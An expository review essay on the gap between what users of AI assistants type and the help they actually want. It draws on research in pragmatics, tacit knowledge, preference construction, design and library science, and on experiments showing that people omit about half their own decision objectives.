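# Can users of AI assistants say in advance what they want? Stated instructions and intended help

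## What an instruction leaves out

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and responds with text, code or images, or by carrying out a task. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, each run on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next.

An *instruction* is what the user writes or says to the assistant. The *intended help* is the outcome and the kind of assistance that the user wants, or would want after seeing the alternatives. Developers train assistants to act on instructions in the hope of delivering the intended help. How well that works depends partly on the assistant and partly on whether users can put what they want into an instruction.

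### How an assistant comes to follow instructions

After its first round of training, a language model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows one such model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then going on to executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar.

Two further stages turn this model into an assistant. In *instruction tuning*, developers keep training the model to predict text, but on requests paired with good answers, until it normally answers requests. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments and can then score any answer. The developers adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become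 more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022. RLHF is now one of several stages, including a newer kind of training that rewards answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

Lambert traces RLHF to problems that are hard to specify and to preferences that people often cannot express. The people who rate answers avoid this difficulty because they only have to pick the better answer, not explain why it is better. Users of the finished assistant, however, usually have to start by putting what they want into words.

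### What "intent" can mean

Researchers often say that an assistant should serve the user's intent, and the word covers several different things. Consider an applicant who asks for a draft of a personal statement, the short essay about oneself that many universities require. (The case comes from *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) by Jo, De Simone and colleagues, a recent statement of the problem.) Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow, and each would have the assistant do something different for her:

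- her instructions: it writes a draft, and any draft will do;
- her expressed intentions: it writes something she could send to this university, true to her own life, though she mentioned neither condition;
- her revealed preferences, meaning what her behaviour suggests she prefers: if she always accepts the most polished version, it gives her more polish;
- her informed preferences: it does what she would ask for if she were rational and knew the relevant facts, including what the admissions committee reads for;
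- her interests: it does what is best for her, which might mean getting her to write the thing herself;
- values: it does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it, and so takes account of fairness to other applicants.

Gabriel finds problems with all of them. Literal obedience can fail a person as it failed King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A clearly expressed intention can still be misinformed. Many different goals fit the same observed behaviour, and people sometimes choose what harms them or learn to want less because they have had little. To work out what someone would want if informed, a designer has to correct the preferences that person shows, and somebody must decide how. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the same list to assistants and warns that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive".

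Intended help includes what the applicant intends and what she would come to want for this task if she knew more of the options and facts. It includes these things whether or not she ought to want them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, rejects "naive instruction-following". Under it, the model should attend to a user's immediate desires and final goals, and also to "background desiderata", standards that the user might not mention even when asked about those goals. For example, someone who wants a bug fixed presumably does not want the program rewritten in another language, but would never think to say so. The constitution describes Anthropic's aims and acknowledges that a trained model may fall short of them.

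### Three claims in one assumption

An assistant can learn what help a user intends from the instruction alone if the user knows the goal, knows what kind of help would serve it, and can put both into words before work starts. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

The applicant may be clear about her goal, a place on a master's course in public health, and still misjudge the help she needs. She asks for a draft because she has seen assistants write drafts, but half an hour of questions about her work might have helped her more. Another applicant might know his goal and how the assistant could help, but be unable to describe the voice he wants on the page.

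A clear instruction is weak evidence that the user knows what she wants. Someone who writes "Six hundred words, formal, start with my volunteering" may have no idea what she wants the statement to get across. The third claim is also limited to what users can say in advance. A person who cannot describe the right tone beforehand may describe it very well after reading one bad draft.

Two papers challenge different parts of the assumption that users can say in advance what they want. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) reject the "Oracle Communication Assumption" that a user's messages always convey the underlying intent accurately and sufficiently. They object that users omit details, rely on mistaken beliefs, phrase things ambiguously, and change their goals without fully saying so. Most of these problems arise when users put an intent into words. In *DiscoverLLM*,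 Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) challenge an earlier step, the "critical assumption" that users begin with fully formed intents. Even perfect communication would not help users who don't yet have a definite intent.

### Four gaps in one request

Suppose the applicant types only, "Write a draft of my personal statement for a master's in public health." Her request is *underspecified* because several materially different results would satisfy it. This is not a fault in itself, since a request that left nothing open would be about as long as the finished work. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, recall the Borges story in which mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire it represents. Some of the details she leaves open also don't matter to her. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, call a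 detail "underconstrained" when any reasonable choice would satisfy the user, which is probably true of her paragraph breaks. Problems arise when she leaves out details that would matter to her, which happens in four ways.

A user may have an *unstated goal*, something she knows and could say but leaves out. For example, she may ask for help with a piece of writing without mentioning that the limit is 500 words or that she does not want her mother's illness included. Perhaps both seemed too obvious to write down, or she was in a hurry. M R and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, that person knows the wood of the table matters more than the food but has not said so.

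A *tacit goal* is one a user would recognise on seeing it but cannot put into words. Suppose an assistant writes her a competent draft that does not sound like her. She could pick at once from three alternative openings, but if asked beforehand what she wanted, she would have said "authentic", which rules out almost nothing. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of their cases is a parent who sets up a system to watch for a toddler "getting into mischief" and knows exactly what counts as mischief but cannot state the criteria.

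A user with an *unformed goal* has nothing yet to recognise. The applicant has worked four years in a hospital laboratory and spent her weekends at a vaccination clinic, but she has not decided whether she is applying to do research or to run services. Each choice would lead to a different statement. Unformed goals are common. Gabriel notes, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, that intentions are typically partial plans whose details people fill in as they go.

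Finally, there may be an *unseen requirement*, something the task demands because of facts she does not know or has wrong. The university has replaced the general statement with a set question this year, and she is working from last year's form. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. An online checkout keeps timing out, so its owner asks an assistant to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The owner withheld nothing, but had not read the logs and reasonably concluded that the payments had failed.

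Three of these four contradict part of the assumption. Users with an unformed goal do not know what they want, users who have not seen a requirement do not know what would serve their goal, and users with a tacit goal cannot say what it is. An unstated goal does not contradict the assumption, because the user could have stated it. The applicant knew about the word limit and could have typed it, but did not. Incomplete instructions therefore do not by themselves show that people are unable to complete them.

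Liu and colleagues examined 100 records of people working with coding assistants and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Some of those users may have been unable to say more, and others may just have been brief. The same analysis found that 52% of the useful requirements users added later could have been inferred from the project files. It is encouraging that an assistant might find such requirements itself, but the analysis doesn't show whether the users knew them all along.

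The line between tacit and unformed goals is the hardest of these to draw. Kim and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal and somehow wrong, so the user asks for "a unique tone" but can't say which when the assistant asks. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. Several turns later, the user arrives at what they want, a narrative that reveals a good deal but is emotionally restrained. It is hard to tell whether the user had that preference from the start or formed it by rejecting drafts.

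Kim and colleagues base their account on the first reading, that people have dispositions the right example brings out, but they acknowledge that some users may form their wishes entirely during the exchange. The difference matters somewhat in practice. If the applicant has a tacit preference, showing her options helps her find it, and a different set of options should lead her to roughly the same preference. If she has not formed one, the options help to form it. Ram and colleagues say that when a system offers candidates to choose from, a different set would have produced a different intent.

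### What a question can recover

The obvious remedy for an incomplete request is a *clarifying question*, which the assistant asks before acting to learn what the request left out. Asking "Is there a word limit?" would reveal the applicant's 500-word limit. Questions work less well for the other gaps, and the reason is easiest to see in *simulated users*, language models that researchers set up to play the user in tests or training. Researchers have to decide what the person being simulated knows, and three recent designs differ on this.

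M R and colleagues start from a complete description of an image, hide some of its details, and rewrite the rest as a short request. A simulated user keeps the full description and uses it to answer the assistant's questions. Every detail missing from the request is therefore something the user wants but hasn't said. Any question about a hidden detail has a true answer, so the assistant's only difficulty is choosing which questions to ask.

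Kim and colleagues give their simulated user a tree of preferences running from vague to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. The user can talk only about preferences it has already discovered. It discovers a preference directly below one of these when the assistant asks about it by name or shows something that satisfies it. A user who has got only as far as "pet" therefore cannot answer "what type of pet?", but would discover the preference for a cat if the assistant asked "would you like a cat?" or showed a draft with a cat in it.

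When Kim and colleagues told two small models, Llama and Qwen, to help users discover what they wanted, the models went about it differently. Llama mostly asked open questions that the simulated users could not answer, and its score for uncovering preferences on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The researchers designed the simulated users to be stumped by open questions, so the results show how much such questions lower scores with users of this kind. Only studies of real people can settle how many users are like that.

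Liu and colleagues place the missing knowledge outside the user. They write R for the task's actual requirements and R̃ for the user's partial and possibly mistaken understanding of them. By asking the user, the assistant can learn only what is in R̃. The rest is in the project's code and records, and if the assistant doesn't look there, the user finds out when something breaks. In the applicant's case, if the assistant asked whether the university had any special requirements, the applicant would sincerely but wrongly say no. The assistant would find the set question if it checked the course website.

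A question can also lead a user to an answer she did not have before. If the assistant asks the undecided applicant what her statement should be about, she may well say "research" because the question seems to call for an answer, and the assistant will then write three confident paragraphs based on a decision she has not made. Or the question may start her thinking and lead her to make the decision properly, which may be the most useful thing a question does for an unformed goal. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their simulated users, whose goals can change when the assistant's question touches on them.

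Ram and colleagues reach a similar view from 198 papers on interactive AI systems. They observe that the same follow-up question can help a user state a settled preference or discover one that is still forming. The systems in their sample tend to offer a range of options if the designer assumed users were undecided, and to propose an interpretation for users to confirm or correct if the designer assumed they had already decided. The coding records designers' assumptions about users, which can be wrong. The applicant's one-line request would read the same whichever gap caused it, and she could easily have all four at once.

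## Theories of why people do not state their goals

People had trouble saying what they wanted long before AI assistants existed, and linguists, philosophers, psychologists, designers and librarians have all tried to explain why. They disagree about how much a person has in mind when making a request, and therefore about whether an assistant should ask questions, show examples or start on the task.

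### Leaving out what the listener can supply

People leave much of what they mean in conversation unsaid, and listeners fill it in without noticing. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained that listeners can do this because they assume speakers are contributing what the exchange needs at that point, as speakers normally do. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and spelled it out in a set of maxims. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Similarly, if someone mending a car needs four screws, a good helper hands over four, not two or six.

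In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would not help if the garage were shut, so the driver concludes that, as far as the passer-by knows, it is open and has petrol to sell. Grice calls an unstated meaning of this kind an *implicature*. To work it out, the listener must know the ordinary meaning of the words, the context and some background facts, and must assume that the speaker knows them too.

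The applicant's request for a draft works the same way. A friend would gather that she wants it in English and about her own life. Saying so might even confuse the friend, and if she added "Please make it true," most friends would wonder why. Grice was not sure that giving too much information breaks any rule, but he pointed out that listeners may look for a reason for the extra detail.

What the applicant leaves out is harder to interpret. In another of Grice's examples, a speaker who is asked where a friend lives answers "Somewhere in the South of France", and the listener infers that he doesn't know the town. By the same reasoning, an assistant could take the applicant's silence about length to mean that she doesn't know the limit, or that there isn't one. But she may just have thought the limit was too obvious to mention. Grice accepted that implicatures can be indeterminate in this way,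 because there can be several possible explanations for what a speaker said.

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, give a mathematical argument that any efficient language will look ambiguous out of context. They take a set M of possible meanings and measure the listener's uncertainty about which one the speaker intends by its entropy:

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

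Here P(m) is the probability of each meaning m. Two equally likely meanings give an entropy of one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer, and eight give three bits. The context C, which includes the situation and everything the listener knows about the world, changes these probabilities. As long as it is informative about the meaning, the average uncertainty left once the listener knows the context is smaller:

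H[M] > H[M|C]

An efficient speaker gives only the information that the context does not, which is H[M|C] bits. If the applicant might want any of eight equally likely kinds of statement, and her tutor can rule out six because he knows the course, she needs to give him only one bit. A stranger who can't rule out any of the eight needs three bits, so the same message would leave the stranger two bits short.

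The proof assumes that speaker and listener use context in nearly the same way, but an assistant may not do so. It may never have seen the course page or the emails in which the applicant discussed her plans, so a request that would be complete for her tutor is underspecified for the assistant. Piantadosi and colleagues tested their predictions on English, German and Dutch, and intend the argument to cover language at every level. Their argument also fits Wasow's complaint, in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, that speakers routinely break Grice's maxim against ambiguity for no apparent purpose. If the context usually makes the meaning clear, speakers have little reason to avoid ambiguity.

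Speakers can also count on the listener to ask for clarification. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she understood it. In this process, which they call *grounding*, one person says something and the other gives evidence of having understood it, until both believe they understand each other well enough for their current purposes. Each success adds to their *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

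So a speaker need not get everything right the first time. Clark and Brennan adopt the principle from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) that people try to minimise the total work that speaker and listener do together. Offering a rough description and letting the listener help often takes less work than composing a perfect one. Sometimes the speaker could not do better alone, because she doesn't know what her listener will understand. Typing takes more effort than talking, which discourages detail, but taking turns is also more awkward on a keyboard, so people try to get more done in each turn. It is unclear from the theory which effect is stronger when someone writes to an assistant.

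On these accounts, the applicant's one line opens an exchange, and an assistant that goes straight to a finished draft treats that line as the whole exchange. Clark and Brennan point out that two partners may have different standards for understanding. For example, a five-year-old may think he has grasped the rules of a game while his father still has serious doubts. Users will often have the stricter standard, as the father does, but they may not find out that the assistant has misunderstood them until the draft arrives.

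### Knowing without being able to say

These theories assume that the speaker could have said more. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, describes knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. People can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance, and may be completely wrong about how they do it. They recognise a familiar face at a glance, although any description they could give would fit millions of others.

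Polanyi's explanation is that people know things in two ways. They know some things by attending to them, and others by relying on them while attending to something else. A batsman relies on his feel for the bat while he watches the ball, and if he looks at the bat he misses. In the same way, people rely on the details of a face to recognise the person, and they cannot attend to those details and rely on them at the same moment. When the applicant reads a draft and feels that it isn't her, she is probably relying on small things, such as the rhythm of the sentences, that she has never looked at separately. If the assistant asks what is wrong, she has to turn her attention to those details, and the impression that guided her may fade. She may also give a confident answer that is mistaken. (Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on how badly people explain their own judgments come up in the next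 section.)

One remedy is to let people recognise what they cannot describe. The British police of Polanyi's day kept a file of 550 slides showing different eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness picked the closest match for each feature, and the police combined them into a face. This picture was only one clue among others. Polanyi also recalls that the spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of him walking about. This suggests that an assistant should show the applicant whole paragraphs rather than a menu of adjectives.

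An assistant given examples still has to work out what the user likes about them. Polanyi notes that someone who defines a word by pointing at instances relies on the learner to see what they have in common. If the applicant picks out two essays she likes, the assistant has to decide whether she likes their warmth or only that both are set in hospitals. Polanyi also thinks that taking a performance apart can deepen a person's understanding of it, provided that she puts it back together afterwards. A good editor might show the applicant that she never uses long sentences, and from then on she could say so herself.

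Polanyi's theory explains why a witness cannot describe a face she has seen and would recognise. It explains less, however, about users who have not yet formed a goal.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Economists traditionally assume that people can rank any set of options and that the ranking does not depend on how they are asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of research against this assumption. Much of it concerns *preference reversals*, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the view that people form their preferences when they are asked for them.

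One theory is that people work out their preferences when someone asks, using whatever method suits the occasion, rather than looking them up in a "master list". When they have to name a price, they may start from a figure in front of them and adjust it, usually imprecisely. When they have to choose, they tend to go by the most important attribute, which also gives them a reason they can defend. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue that consumers often have no well-defined preferences because they lack the mental capacity to work them all out in advance, so they use strategies that suit the task.

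The applicant will therefore answer a question about tone, but her answer will depend partly on how the assistant asks. If she has to choose between two openings, she may take the one about the vaccination clinic because it is obviously relevant to public health, but she may favour the other if she has to rate each for warmth and formality. She had no preference before the assistant asked, so neither answer misreports one.

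A better question would not solve this problem. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who survey the public about the value of wetlands or clean air should work as architects, helping to build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one that already exists. He also discusses the philosopher MacLean's argument about informed consent in medicine, that a doctor who lays out the options helps construct the patient's preference and should do so knowingly, taking care not to dominate. An assistant that offers the applicant three possible themes is in a similar position.

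Some economists and psychologists think that this goes too far. Plott (1996) proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice to find them. In his view, people's first choices in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive, but with repetition and feedback they learn to choose what they really want. According to Slovic, Plott and Grether ran experiments in 1979 to discredit the psychologists' findings, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. This partly supports Plott, but heavy penalties could also teach people to be consistent without revealing anything they wanted beforehand.

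Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, defends a different sort of stability. He argues that people have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like certain things and may lie dormant until people encounter those things. Someone may have no opinion about pillow firmness and still be disposed to sleep well on one pillow and badly on another. Kim and colleagues use much the same idea in their simulated users, who discover that they want a cat when the assistant shows them one.

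The views are easier to reconcile for some tasks than for others. Slovic writes about choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, while Plott's mechanism depends on repetition. A manager who asks an assistant for the same report every Monday will soon learn what she likes in it. The applicant will probably write one or two personal statements in her life and won't find out which sentence got her in. Even if she has a stable preference, she has little chance to discover it by practice.

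### Goals that take shape in the work

Design researchers study work that takes days or months, not just single choices. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, considers an architect who has agreed to design a house. The architect starts without a complete list of requirements or a definite test for a finished design. Working on one part brings further requirements to mind, so the problem gains structure as the work proceeds. Each small part may be well defined even though the whole is not.

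People may not state a goal in advance because they form it while working. In *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön (1983) describes an architecture student, Petra, who cannot fit her school building to a sloping site. Her teacher, Quist, starts drawing classrooms down the slope, sees spaces in the sketch that he had not planned and could not have listed beforehand, and changes his idea of what the building should be. *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (Flower and Hayes, 1981) reports a similar finding from writers who thought aloud as they worked. The writers set themselves new goals as they went and sometimes replaced their main goal because of what they had learned by writing. Ram and colleagues cite a related argument by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, that people use plans as a resource and depart from them as circumstances change.

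Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that clients who commission software do not know what they want in the detail a program requires, and that even with an engineer's help they cannot specify it fully before trying some versions. He therefore recommended building quick prototypes and adding to the software a little at a time.

These writers would expect the assistant's early questions to get uninformative answers. The applicant who has not decided between research and running services may decide once she sees how a paragraph about each would read. But they differ on whether the person deciding has to do the work herself. Quist learns from the drawing by making it himself, and the writers Flower and Hayes describe learn by writing, while Brooks's client only has to try what someone else has built. If Brooks is right, an assistant can help the applicant decide by producing rough drafts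 for her to react to. But if she would make up her mind by writing, a draft from the assistant takes away her chance to do so.

### Asking about what one does not know

Librarians meet a special version of the problem, because their users come precisely to find out what they don't know. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, distinguished four levels of question:

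- the visceral need, a vague dissatisfaction that the person may be unable to put into words;
- the conscious need, a rambling and ambiguous description in the person's mind;
- the formalised need, a clear statement of the question;
- the compromised need, the question as the person actually puts it to the library, adapted to what she thinks the library holds and how it is organised.

The librarian hears only the last of these and has to infer the others. Taylor found that skilled librarians ask about the subject, but also why the person needs the information and what sort of answer would be acceptable. An assistant's users may compromise in the same way. The applicant who asks for a draft may need to make sense of four years in a laboratory.

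Belkin (1980), in *Anomalous States of Knowledge as a Basis for Information Retrieval*, explained why the early levels are hard to express. A person looks for information when she notices an anomaly, which is a gap or inconsistency in what she knows about a topic. To specify what would remove the anomaly, she would need the knowledge she lacks. Yet retrieval systems of the time were built for queries that described the wanted document. Belkin proposed that systems should have people describe their problem instead, since they can usually say what they are trying to do and where they are stuck.

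So the wording of a clarifying question should matter. The applicant can answer "What is worrying you about this application?", but to answer "What should the statement cover?" she would already need to know the solution. Belkin's account, however, starts with a person who senses that something is missing. The owner of the checkout that kept timing out had no such feeling, and none of these theories was developed for someone in his position.

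### Picturing what the assistant could do

Unlike a library catalogue or a calculator, a language model accepts almost any request, so the user gets few hints about what to ask for. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) starts from the designer Donald Norman's model of how people use machines, in which a user has a goal, forms an intention, and then works out which actions will carry it out. Designers concentrated on the actions and took the intention as given. With a language model, the actions amount to typing, and forming the intention becomes the hard part. Subramonyam and colleagues use the term *gulf of envisioning* for the distance between a user's first idea and a request that would get a good result, and they divide it into three gaps.

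The *capability gap* concerns what the task should be and how to do it. Someone who asks an assistant to cut a two-page text to one page has not decided what to keep, and may not realise that there are choices to make. People who hand over a task miss the reminders they would get while doing it themselves. Making a sandwich, for example, brings back steps that people often forget when explaining how to make one.

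The *instruction gap* arises when a user knows roughly what she wants but not which words will produce it. This was a particular problem with the models of the time, because small changes in a request could give very different results. Better models may have narrowed this gap without narrowing the others.

The *intentionality gap* appears when the result arrives. A user who goes straight from a goal to a finished text has skipped the planning that would have given her a standard to judge it by. She can see that the toast for her friend's retirement is competent, but finds it hard to say whether it could be better or how. (A later summary, Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, swaps the names of the capability and intentionality gaps, so the descriptions are safer than the labels.)

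A short request can still be sensible, because planning takes effort. If any decent toast will do, it is reasonable to state the goal and accept the result. But Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people become attached to the first solution they see and make small improvements to it instead of looking for others, and that those with the least developed intentions may be the most susceptible. They suggest tools that prompt the user to plan, for instance by asking who the audience is. They also cite a study of artists who were setting up a still life. Those who spent longer handling and rearranging the objects produced work that experts judged more original, and they had more professional success years later. Exploration may have improved their work, or better artists may explore more.

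Brooks gave nearly the opposite advice. He wanted clients to see a version early because they could not specify one, whereas Subramonyam and colleagues fear that an early version will stop users from finding out what they want. Both could be right about different users. A client who expects to discard a prototype and pay an engineer to build another has less reason to keep it than an applicant who receives 600 polished words at eleven at night. Subramonyam and colleagues offer a theory and an analysis of existing tools, and take their evidence about fixation from earlier studies of design and problem solving. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) begin their discussion of design challenges with the same difficulty in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

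Only the last of these theories is about language models, so most of the predictions below are inferences from what the theorists wrote about conversations, purchases, buildings and libraries.

| Theory | Gap it explains | If the assistant asks | If it shows examples | If it acts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and shared context (Grice; Clark and Brennan; Piantadosi and colleagues) | Unstated goals | The user knows the answer and gives it | Works, but a question is usually quicker | Works only if the assistant has the context the user relied on |
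| Tacit knowledge (Polanyi) | Tacit goals | Vague or mistaken answers | Works if the examples are full enough to recognise | The user can tell that the result is wrong, but not why |
| Constructed preferences (Slovic; Bettman and colleagues) | Unformed goals | The answer depends on how the assistant asks | The preference depends on which examples it picks | The first result becomes the starting point for the preference |
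| Discovered or inherent preferences (Plott; Simonson) | Goals the user has but has not yet found, which look unformed | Unreliable answers until the user has some experience | Works, given enough variety | Works if the user can try and correct several versions |
| Goals formed through work (Simon; Schön; Flower and Hayes; Brooks) | Unformed goals | Thin answers early, better ones later | Helps, especially if the user works on them | Helps if the user treats the result as a trial (Brooks); may replace the work that forms the goal (Flower and Hayes) |
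| Incomplete knowledge (Taylor; Belkin) | Unformed goals, and unseen requirements that the user suspects | Works if the question is about the problem, not the solution | May help the user see what is missing | Risks a good answer to a compromised question |
| Gulf of envisioning (Subramonyam and colleagues) | Unformed goals, and goals the user cannot turn into a request | Works if the question makes the user plan | Shows what is possible, but may narrow the search | Risks fixation on the first result |

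## Experiments on listing objectives and describing tasks

Researchers can test how much people have in mind beforehand by asking them to list everything they want from a decision, then showing them a list of objectives they might have included. This test doesn't involve an assistant.

### What people leave off their own lists

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) ran three such studies with MBA students. The students first wrote down every objective that mattered to them, meaning anything they wanted to achieve through the decision, such as keeping costs down. They then read a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already written in some form. The researchers counted the other ticked objectives as ones the students had recognised but failed to produce.

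The first two studies were about choosing a business school, which the students had recently done. In the third, students were in the middle of choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people.

| Study | Students | Relevant objectives they had listed | Relevant objectives they had missed | Share missed |
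|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, full-time students | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 56% |
| Business school, weekend students | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 54% |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 53% |

The paper's abstract puts the omissions at "nearly half", but in all three studies the average was slightly over half. The week of thinking made little difference.

The internship students rated the objectives they had missed nearly as important as those they had listed themselves, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a nine-point scale. In the first study, 71% of students had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and in the second, 79% had.

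Most students listed the objective they later ranked first, but 10% missed it in the first study and 35% in the second. The second group ranked their objectives a week after listing them, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of. Bond and colleagues therefore suspect that students in the first study had favoured their own ideas. Some students' priorities may also have changed during the week.

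The paper also describes a business case from 1995, when Keeney helped Seagate, a disc drive maker, set objectives for a new software company it had assembled from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, but each had mentioned only 14 (36%) on average, and only one had mentioned more than half.

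This is weaker evidence than the student studies provide. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but they did not individually say which objectives had been their own. An executive who never mentioned career growth for employees may have endorsed it without ever having had it as a goal.

### Whether recognising a goal shows that it was there before

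The same doubt applies to the students. Suppose the applicant lists what she wants from a master's course, then sees "opportunities to work with local clinics" on a master list and ticks it. She may have wanted this all along and forgotten to write it down, started wanting it when she read the line, or ticked it because it would seem odd not to.

Bond and colleagues address only the last of these possibilities. Their participants were anonymous, and people who ticked items just to look thorough would probably not have rated them as highly important. When the internship students rated their objectives, the researchers also included one that nobody had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees", and it scored only 2.9. Another, which few students had ticked on the master list, scored 4.7. The students were clearly not rating everything as important. But the mentoring item was not on the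 master list, so it is unclear how many would have ticked a plausible objective that they did not care about.

These results don't show that the objectives existed beforehand, because someone can sincerely give a high rating to a goal she formed a minute ago. The researchers acknowledge in their second paper that people may either recall objectives they already have or construct them from more general knowledge.

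The size of the shortfall also depends on how finely the master list divides objectives. The internship list had separate entries for a better chance of full-time offers, a possible offer from the same firm, and a stronger résumé. A student who wrote "get a good job afterwards" could match this to all three, but if she matched it to only one, the other two counted as omissions. On the other hand, the researchers accepted some very generous matches, such as one student's claim that "provides an enjoyable environment" was the same as making good networking contacts. Bond and colleagues think such matches made the students' own lists look more complete than they were.

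The method therefore measures the total shortfall but doesn't separate its causes. A missed objective could have been an unstated, tacit or unformed goal. In principle, it could also have been an unseen requirement. For example, one item on the internship list was that the company sponsors work visas, and a foreign student might have learned from it that some companies don't. But the students themselves judged which objectives were relevant, so the method would miss any requirement they didn't recognise.

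Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that omitting objectives leads to worse decisions. A student who forgot to list "is enjoyable to do" might still have turned down a dull internship.

### Prompts that contain no answers

Asking people for more without suggesting anything is a better way to find out what they already had in mind. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) did this in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* while investigating why people miss objectives. They considered two explanations. People might not think *broadly* enough, so they overlook whole categories of objectives, or they might not think *deeply* enough, so they stop early within the categories they consider.

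They began by asking 94 students to list their objectives in buying a poster, tick others on a master list, and explain why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they had not thought enough. Only 6% said they could not put their objectives into words. If the students were right about themselves, tacit goals were rare even in choosing a poster, where they ought to be common because much of the choice is a matter of taste.

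The researchers then returned to the 2008 data and sorted each master list into four categories. If people think narrowly, they should list many objectives in one category and few in another. In the first business-school study, students listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. If each student had listed the same proportion in every category, the figures would have been 1.84 and 1.36.

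This comparison proves little. The researchers ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student listed in them, so the first was bound to look unusually full and the last unusually empty. If a student lists six of fourteen relevant objectives at random, and the fourteen fall into four categories of three or four each, her fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the listed objectives on average and her emptiest about 0.6. The students' results were close to this.

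The experiments with prompts are more informative. In the largest, 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship, an average of 6.4 each, and then received one of six requests to add more. One request was simply to review the list. The other five began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt and can usually think of more.

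| Request | Average number added | Share who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

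The warning made the biggest difference. Students who were only asked to check their lists mostly thought them complete, but after being told they had probably missed something, nearly nine in ten found more objectives. The warning did not mention any particular objective, so the students thought of the additions themselves. This is the best evidence in either paper that many omissions are unstated goals, which people can supply if they have a reason to keep looking. It also suggests that when an assistant asks "Anything else?", users will usually say no even if they have more goals.

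The totals probably overstate how much was new. In a smaller study, 20 doctoral students added an average of 4.5 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, but these additions covered only 2.9 objectives on the master list that their earlier answers had not. People asked for nine more objectives may also make some up. In the internship experiment, the added objectives scored about as high for importance as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28), but the warning had told the students that the objectives people miss are "just as important".

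Category names helped less consistently. The doctoral students made their additions under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", but this was also their second try, which may have helped instead. In another experiment, 158 MBA students had only one try. Those given category names listed 12.7 objectives on average and the others 9.2, but both groups missed an average of 7.9 objectives on the master list. In the internship experiment, adding category names to the warning produced no reliable gain over the warning alone.

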